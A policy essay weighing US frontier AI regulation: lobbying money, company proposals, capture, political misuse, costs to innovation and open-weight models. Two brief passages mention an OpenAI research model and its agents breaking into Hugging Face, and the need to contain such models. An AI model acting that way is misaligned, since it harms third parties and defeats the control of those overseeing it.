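Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

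Election spending is far larger. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. NOTUS reports that the Leading the Future network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and that its main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

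Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. A spokesman said the money could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports a second $20 million gift in July.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that writing an AI law would endanger their careers. But in November most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

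Public First Action's $80 million is on the side of regulation, so an advocate of regulation was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The totals don't show whether either side wants good policy, since a company would also lobby hard for a rule that benefits everyone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The companies' own proposals are better evidence of what they want. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on 10 June, just before the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

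| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "The most capable" models, with no figure | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Smaller companies under Anthropic's plan; unclear under OpenAI's |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for specific functions | Large developers, more so under OpenAI's plan |
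| Liability | No blanket protection from lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | People harmed by a model |
| Testing | CAISI tests models before public release | An independent evaluator examines models and publishes a review of the developer's risk report | The public, if the testers are competent and independent |
| Power to stop a model | None for CAISI | Several options, including bans on further releases | Developers under OpenAI's plan; the public, or a hostile government, under Anthropic's |

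Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan argues that the testing rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because a developer may release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. At the recent rate of six new models in three months, if CAISI could finish only four reviews on time, two models would get through without a completed test. Opponents could therefore weaken the law without amending it, by keeping CAISI's budget small. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

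Khan sees the benchmarks as an even more lasting source of influence. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, using the developers' data. Whoever shapes a measure helps to decide what counts as dangerous, whatever the statute says. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say itself. Khan also questions the need for private assessors, since the government could examine about five developers on its own.

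Other parts of the blueprint would help OpenAI more directly. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had gone through a recognised evaluation. Khan warns that this could limit agencies to a short list of established suppliers. OpenAI also asks for legal certainty that developers may cooperate on safety. Existing protections for cooperation mostly cover sharing narrow facts about cyberattacks. If Congress made the new protection too broad, rivals could use it to agree on when to release models.

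OpenAI's blueprint could leave the same gap as the FRONTIER Act, by ending state laws before their federal replacements work. It would override state laws once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place, but many of the tests that the framework needs do not exist.

Anthropic's framework is harder to explain as self-protection. It would let Congress create a power to stop Anthropic's own models, and its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most new competitors. But Anthropic already publishes the kind of risk reports that the framework would make compulsory, so the rule would be a smaller burden on Anthropic than on a rival that publishes little. The framework's definition of a reportable incident also suits Anthropic, because it is as narrow as California's on loss of control and would probably not have covered the Medicare breach.

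James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle quotes, says that regulation "hinders your competitors". Even a good rule can do this. For example, a ban on lead paint helps manufacturers that have already stopped using lead.

ARI objects instead that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Anthropic's proposal comes closest, since one of its options would allow fines for releasing a model with poorly controlled risks. But the agency could act only on a finding by the developer or its evaluator, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal.

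### What would count against the capture thesis

A critic can fit almost any conduct to the capture thesis, reading a company's support for a rule as an attempt to keep rivals out and its opposition as an attempt to avoid control. The thesis is testable only if critics say in advance what evidence would count against it.

Stigler's version of the capture argument would be hard to defend if the leading developers supported exemptions for smaller ones, accepted duties that cost them more than they cost their rivals, and faced new competitors after the law took effect. Anthropic's thresholds fit the first condition. The relevant laws are too new for anyone to check the third.

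The weak-rules version of the capture argument would be less plausible if legislators passed strong measures over the leading developers' objections, if a regulator imposed costly orders on them and enforced those orders, or if the companies lobbied for a large CAISI budget. OpenAI does call for proper funding, but California dropped its planned Frontier Model Division after Anthropic and others objected, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law mirrored what companies already did. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

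That record supports the weak-rules version of capture more than Stigler's. It does not prove capture, because cautious legislators might have chosen the same modest rules without any lobbying. A critic would also have to show that the stricter version of the rules would have served the public better.

### A regulator that serves the government of the day

In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, told aides that the newspaper would have "damnable" problems renewing the licences of its television stations. Nixon's allies were soon among those challenging the renewal of its two Florida stations' licences. The stations kept their licences, but only after an expensive legal fight. The law required the Federal Communications Commission to judge renewals by the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a standard so vague that almost any challenger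 could argue a station had failed to meet it.

A frontier AI regulator could give a president the same opportunity, because officials could put pressure on a developer by delaying permission without ever refusing it. Suppose a new model would bring its developer $20 million a day. A 30-day delay would cost the developer $600 million. If officials hinted that changing how the model answers questions about the president would speed up the review, the developer might agree to do it, and no court could review the hint.

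In another example, from the Center for American Progress, an administration could name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank opposes the Trump administration, but a president of either party could do the same under secret rules. The government already tries to influence models' output through a 2025 order against "woke AI", which sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. Control over releases would extend that influence to the models everyone else uses.

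Londoño argues in a July article for the Cato Institute that any agency with power over releases will probably be at risk of both capture by industry and use by the government to punish companies it dislikes. The narrow statute Londoño wants would therefore need to require the agency to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

The Center for American Progress worries less about a president's power to restrict a model. It proposes disclosure and court review that would apply no matter which legal authority the president used. That condition is valuable because it would prevent officials from avoiding the safeguards by switching to export controls.

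The think tank's suggestion of a congressional override is weaker than it sounds, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress has not been able to cancel an executive decision simply by voting against it. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making every order expire after, say, 30 days unless a court or a new statute extended it, but a 30-day order could still ruin a product launch or affect an election.

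### How the safeguards have worked elsewhere

Published criteria make favouritism easier to see. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an unqualified evaluator, and would have to treat equally capable models the same way. But officials could then do little about a danger that nobody had thought to list.

Deadlines stop officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. A 1992 law set deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews and introduced fees to pay for more staff. Reviews had often taken two years or more, and the FDA then cut them to about one. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. Although the FDA disputed the data, the finding is still a warning for a regulator whose deadline might be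 only 30 days.

Written reasons and court review can protect the public as well as companies. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court held that officials had not properly explained the decision, and the government brought back a version of the rule in 1984. Industry can also use these safeguards to defeat regulation. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of a ban on asbestos that the Environmental Protection Agency had spent ten years preparing. The agency took until 2024 to ban the last type of asbestos still in use.

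Public-interest seats on a board help only if there are enough of them. North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer representative when it ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it.

The evidence on people who move between regulators and industry is mixed. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that, on the whole, those who later joined private law firms had been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough showed employers their skill. An AI tester deciding whether a score is acceptable could, like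 a patent examiner, do a future employer a favour that outsiders would barely notice.

A waiting period before such jobs would therefore make sense, but officials also have to recognise conflicts of interest. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise them. OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary government posts for AI researchers but does not mention waiting periods or rules about which cases they may handle.

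A levy prevents companies from withholding money from their regulator only if they cannot switch to another one. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, relied on fees from those banks, and a bank could leave by changing its type of licence. Washington Mutual, which had supplied at least 12 per cent of the office's income, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator funded by a levy would depend even more heavily on each one.

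The law behind the FDA's fees has a different weakness, which is that Congress has to renew it every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with drug companies. An AI levy should therefore be permanent, and developers should have no part in setting the regulator's targets.

### When one cure makes the other danger worse

Measures against political control often increase dependence on industry. A private testing body can keep its staff when a new president takes office, but it needs the developers' money and often their permission to examine models. If Congress instead moved the testers into a government department to free them from industry, the president would gain more control over them.

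Staffing rules involve the same conflict. A five-year ban on working for a developer would make officials less eager to please a future employer, but it would also put off many of the people who can test a frontier model. The regulator would have to rely more on the companies' own measurements. A one-year ban, with a rule against handling a former employer's cases, would keep more expertise while still reducing officials' incentive to please a future employer.

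Missed deadlines raise the same conflict. Automatic refusal after a missed deadline would stop developers from benefiting when the regulator is underfunded, but it would let a president block a company by leaving the regulator short of staff. Khan's limited extension would reduce both risks.

Publishing test results is one of the few measures that works against both industry capture and political control. If a regulator blocked one model and cleared another with a worse score, outsiders could see the difference and ask for an explanation, whether the cause was a company's influence or pressure from an angry president. But the regulator would have to keep some results on hacking and biological weapons secret, and those are the results most likely to decide whether a model reaches the public.

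## Costs to innovation, smaller developers and open models

A regulator that neither industry nor the president controlled would still have drawbacks. Critics argue that reviews keep useful models from people who need them and that only large companies can afford to comply. They also argue that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped new reactors and an AI regulator could do the same to models, and that foreign and open-weight models make regulation pointless. The drawbacks depend heavily on which powers the regulator has. Requiring companies to report incidents doesn't delay releases, but requiring approval before release can delay every model the rule covers.

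### What a delay costs

Frontier models go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and followed it with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, according to the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). There seems to be no good published estimate of what society loses when a frontier model arrives a day late. The table assumes, for illustration, that each new model is worth $10 million a day more to its users than the one it replaces.

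| Length of review | Share of an 84-day product cycle | Benefit withheld per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17% | $140 million |
| 30 days | 36% | $300 million |
| 45 days | 54% | $450 million |
| 90 days | 107% | $900 million |

The percentages make the delay look worse than it is. If every model waits 45 days, so does its replacement, and each model still leads for 84 days. Users get each model 45 days later than they otherwise would, which matters little for a minor update but a great deal for a model that can do something new. A 90-day review is harder to defend, because the developer would often have the next model ready before officials had cleared the last one.

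A review also delays a release less if it overlaps with work the developer does anyway. If a company spends three weeks on its own final tests, a 30-day review that starts at the same time adds only nine days. But the review will overrun if the government lacks staff. The June executive order relied partly on the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, to increase cyber hiring. The programme had brought in just 10 employees by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

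Delay can be dangerous for people who defend computer networks, because attackers do not wait for a review. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A browser maker that has to wait a month for a better American model loses time it could have spent finding such flaws first. Officials could avoid most of this harm by giving selected defenders access when the review begins. The June order instead puts the government's 30 days before defenders' access.

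In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for internal research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in the forecast, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were no longer than this because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. A review before public release wouldn't restrict internal research, so it would probably slow the frontier less and be worse for customers.

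Developers can also do more safety research without delaying any release. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, so customers get less service but capability research continues at the same pace. If development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, making this shift early reduces the chance to 51 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. These results depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

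Rejecting a statutory review would not guarantee prompt releases either. In August, ARI (2026) described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". By then, Anthropic had lost 18 days of Fable 5 sales, and OpenAI had waited 12 days to launch GPT-5.6 widely. Companies can plan for a fixed 30-day review, unlike a letter that arrives three days after launch.

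### Compliance costs and small developers

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company of any size. Suppose lawyers, security staff and an annual audit cost $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $60 billion, 1 per cent for one that earns $500 million and 25 per cent for a start-up that earns $20 million. A law that applied to all three might force the start-up to close while barely affecting the largest developer.

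There seems to be no reliable estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer. Figures cited in the debate are for other kinds of law. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* cites an official estimate that privacy risk assessments would cost Californian businesses a total of $89 million to $354 million in the first year. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Both measures apply to ordinary businesses that use software, so their costs are a poor guide to those of laws aimed at a handful of developers, most of whom already write safety frameworks.

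The best evidence that compliance can shut out small companies comes from European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, applies to companies of almost every size. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that it led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the fall in new ones probably deprived people of some products they would have liked.

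American frontier laws avoid most of this problem through their thresholds. Under the RAISE Act, a company that only hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them is not a frontier developer, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that builds a tutoring service on Claude therefore has no obligations under the act. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that accredited universities are exempt for academic research. Smaller frontier developers must still produce a transparency report, but this burden is light compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

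A smaller problem is that a developer that crosses the $500 million line takes on all the heaviest duties at once, which gives it a reason to delay growth or sell itself to a larger rival. Legislators could phase the duties in over two or three years. Thresholds would protect small companies less well under a licensing law, because the few new developers that reached the frontier would have to pay for a full application before they earned anything from the model.

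### Regulating the company instead of the model

A compute threshold that exempts small developers can also exempt a dangerous model. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3 with little extra computation, and Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out in January 2025. R1 was not a catastrophic danger, but if a frontier model can break into a power grid, an efficient copy trained below the threshold might soon be able to do the same.

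Large developers also make small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which was better at coding and mathematics than many much larger models. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would almost certainly not have covered it. They also doubt that lawmakers can define training computation clearly. A statute would have to settle whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data, whether to count a failed run twice after a restart, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while in use. States could settle these questions differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

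A threshold based on dangerous capabilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them, because the law covers a developer only if someone discovers the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The law could then apply to everything the developer does, including its small models, its internal use of AI, and how it vets employees and protects secret training methods. It could require regular reports on any major new capability, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

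They compare this with US regulation of drugs and banks. The government can approve a drug as a product because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Supervisors watch the bank itself because it can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. Frontier AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their models. Under such a law, OpenAI would have been a regulated company throughout its work on the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

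A developer might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research budget between subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that the split would be easy to spot.

The proposal works less well for a dangerous model from a small company. A laboratory that spends $50 million a year would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, however capable its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. They would cautiously consider an extra trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. CAISI could make that trigger more practical by testing small developers' published models itself, so that the law would not rely on companies to look for evidence that would subject them to regulation.

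Some experts still support compute thresholds. The expert group behind SB 53 thought training thresholds might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's criteria already include a developer's AI spending as well as its models, and such a spending test seems the better main trigger for rules about internal use and security.

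### Nuclear power, aviation and medicines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975. No reactor whose developer applied to it for permission to build produced commercial power until 2023, when the first of two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in 1990 that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, after adjusting for inflation. Officials often changed the requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

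There were other causes too. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. Utilities found they had ordered more plants than they needed and began cancelling orders years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Studies also attribute only part of the rise in reactor construction costs to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of the increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

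These findings don't rule out the regulator as a cause, since a rule change can create more engineering work and leave builders idle. But Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that construction costs in South Korea had fallen over time. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so licensing alone can't explain the American record. Building similar designs repeatedly probably helped lower South Korea's costs.

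Vogtle shows how much can go wrong after approval. The NRC licensed the new units in 2012, about four years after the application. They took about seven years longer than planned and cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original budget. The builders had started with an incomplete design, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The NRC also licensed two similar reactors in South Carolina, but their owners abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

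Licensing was still a heavy burden. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on one application. Cautious decisions also led to deaths from air pollution, because utilities burned coal in place of some of the missing nuclear power. An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting the requirements for each review at the start, changing them only if a new danger appears, and counting what people lose when it blocks a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

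Aviation has grown enormously under strict approval rules. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of that improvement came from better engines, navigation and training, but regulators made many of these advances compulsory. Weak oversight has harmed both passengers and the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and American authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

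The best measurements of the harm done by regulatory delay come from medicines. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after Congress required proof that drugs worked, and concluded that the law had done more harm than good. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law on drug company fees. They estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. Those gains came largely from hiring more reviewers, so they are at least as good an argument for a well-funded regulator as for a weak one. Caution can also prevent harm. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

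Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI, because the harm a review might prevent has not happened. The federal government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter suggests that the government start by running the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The results would be rough, but officials could weigh them against the cost of delay.

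### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and an American regulator has no power to license a laboratory in Beijing. If an equally capable model is free to download, a rule for American companies may inconvenience honest users without affecting criminals.

The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights in November. Raschka compares only public models, so the true gap is larger if American developers have stronger models they haven't released.

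Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, found a longer gap in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute had measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organisations use different tests, so the figures do not show whether the gap has widened since.

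Safeguards on these models are weak. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was no longer possible to restrict strong hacking ability to well-meaning people. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, questions how much danger there was to begin with. Lambert wrote in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert judged GLM-5.3 to be about as capable, and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. Later that month, after a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October", Lambert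 (2026) largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert also noted that a working attack on a browser is only one of several steps towards actual harm.

A month or two without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, and the October flaws are weak evidence of danger, since defenders found and fixed many of them. It is more useful to ask how people use the months before a capability becomes freely available, which AISI calls "preparation time". Software companies can use those months to repair their products, but a six-month delay will not protect hospitals that take a year to install the repairs.

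Some risks do not depend on open weights. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer, and OpenAI still needs to contain its next research model even when a model three months behind the frontier can be downloaded. Rules on internal testing, security and incident reports would keep most of their value even if every older model were free to download.

The case for blocking American open-weight releases is currently weaker. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December, when by Raschka's measure it was 175 days behind the frontier. Kimi, a stronger Chinese model, had already been available for almost four weeks. Blocking Ergo would have pushed American users towards Kimi and kept little from criminals. A regulator should probably step in only if a model adds a dangerous ability that people cannot already download, for instance in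 biology.

Such restraint would also preserve the benefits of open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on a phone with no signal. Safety researchers also need open weights so that they can examine a model's internals without asking its developer. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

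Besides regulating models, governments can pay for faster software repairs, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and control exports of advanced chips. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chip controls can slow the training of the next Chinese model and limit how many agents an attacker can run at once. They do little about older models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

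### The American lead over China

President Trump cancelled the signing of the first review order in May because he feared it could weaken the country's lead in AI, and many opponents of regulation share that fear. How much a rule would harm innovation depends on whether it holds back the release of finished products or slows research.

If Chinese developers kept to their schedule, a 30-day review of American models before release would cut their 93-day public lead over Kimi to 63 days, a 45-day review would cut it to 48, and a 90-day review would cut it to 3. This loss would happen only once, because American researchers could keep working with the finished model during the review. Chinese developers might also be delayed, since some of them train their models partly on the answers of American models and would have to wait for those models to be released.

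A rule that slowed research would do more damage over time. If it slowed American progress by 10 per cent while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose about 36 days a year, and a 93-day lead would be gone in about two and a half years. This is the strongest reason to be wary of long national pauses without an agreement that includes China.

Supporters of regulation reply that China already reviews public AI services before launch, and that its best model is still only three months behind. Those reviews mostly concern political content, so they may take less time than tests for dangerous abilities would. But the large difference in computing power probably explains more of the gap than either country's rules do.

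Some regulation could protect the American lead. A spy who copied the weights of the best American model would wipe out that lead in a day, and Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies were guarding against such theft. A compulsory security standard would cost developers money and make their work somewhat less convenient, but if it prevented one theft, it would save more of the lead than a 90-day review would lose.
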